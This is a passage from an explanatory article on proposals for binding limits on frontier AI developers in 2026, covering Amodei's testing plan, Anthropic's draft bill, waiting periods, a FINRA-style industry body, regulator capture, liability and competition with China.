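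The voluntary White House accord of September is missing from the table because nobody can enforce it.

### Proposals for binding limits

In June 2026, just before the government acted against his company's models, Amodei proposed compulsory testing before release. He compared frontier models with aircraft, which need safety certification. A government agency or government-licensed private testers would examine each model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

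A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress was narrower. It leaked in October, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and a federal judge would have to agree. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise this part.

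Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, which sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them in detail:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would have to publish serious incidents.
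- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

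States could pass stricter rules in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the law.

The November plan covers internal use, where breaches are hardest for rivals to detect. It also applies the same waiting period to every frontier company, which gives each one an assurance a voluntary 14-day rule cannot provide. But Tech Trenches points out that Amodei named no bill, sponsor or congressional committee for the waiting period.

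An industry body with statutory powers would be another way to bind rivals. American stockbrokers, for example, generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its tests faster than Congress can change a statute. Unlike Responsible Care in the chemical industry, it could punish members that ignored the rules. If a government agency had to approve those rules, developers might also face less antitrust risk than under a private agreement.

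| Proposal | Who could stop a developer | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testing plan, June | The government, after outside tests | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A model that poses an imminent and very large risk |
| Amodei's principles, November | A government agency | Training, internal use or release |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The body, under government supervision | Whatever its statute covered |

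Compulsory audits would add little if nobody had to act on the results. thezvi also notes that major developers already test their models before release, and he doubts that a company determined to get a good result would have trouble manipulating a required risk report. Letting auditors choose their own tests would make manipulation harder.

### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused frontier developers of writing rules for their own benefit, also thinks the regulator would be the weakest point of Amodei's November plan. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Such an official could favour a politically connected company or punish one that criticised the government.

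Amodei had partly answered this in June, when he wrote that any power to block a model should cover only the four named dangers and include protection against political favouritism. A court hearing like the one in the October draft would also help, though it could be slow. The June order weakens Le Pogam's objection as an argument against legislation, because the government took two models offline without an AI law, any published tests or a prior hearing. A good statute could give officials more power in some respects while leaving them less free to act arbitrarily.

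An industry body would be more exposed to capture by large companies, since they would know the most about the technology and would probably pay most of the body's costs. Funding its tests with public money, or giving seats to smaller developers and independent researchers, could reduce this advantage but not remove it.

### Regulators that are slow or wrong

Regulators can also make honest mistakes. Amodei accepts the long-standing argument that officials often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He adds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought this counted against strict rules for AI, because nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them.

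Mistakenly ordering a developer to withdraw a model does more harm when models become outdated quickly. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first six months, a mistaken three-week ban takes up about a ninth of that time. It also interrupts customers who have built the model into their work. But a release that a regulator wrongly allows can do much more damage, and nobody can reverse it if the developer has published the weights. Temporary bans would limit the harm from mistaken orders if the government had to publish its evidence by a fixed date or let the model return.

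Critics of advance approval sometimes prefer to rely on liability. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown but said developers carry enormous liabilities if their models do damage, according to Tom's Hardware. The threat of lawsuits can restrain developers without requiring a regulator to predict each danger. But it works poorly when the damage from a disaster would exceed the company's assets, and victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Amodei and thezvi both want liability to remain alongside regulation, partly because they think neither would be enough alone.

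Congress may also be too slow to pass any of these proposals. According to Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and his party won that majority in November. But Trump opposes slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Developers therefore cannot yet count on a federal rule to restrain their rivals.

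### Rivals beyond the law's reach

An American waiting period would not bind a Chinese developer that trains its models in China. Amodei estimates that US frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies made two large advances a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, the waits would add up to four to six months a year. The lead would shrink by at most that much, since researchers could continue with older models and use the new one for safety work, but four to six months is still large compared with the lead.

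Amodei thinks the United States can slow Chinese developers in other ways. thezvi reports that he supports three bills on chip exports and related controls, including the Chip Security Act. Stricter controls might preserve the US lead during a waiting period, but chips already in China would keep working, and Chinese companies could use more domestic ones. The US government could also shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close. Each American company would then be less sure that the others would keep waiting, because they would all expect the limit to end under pressure.
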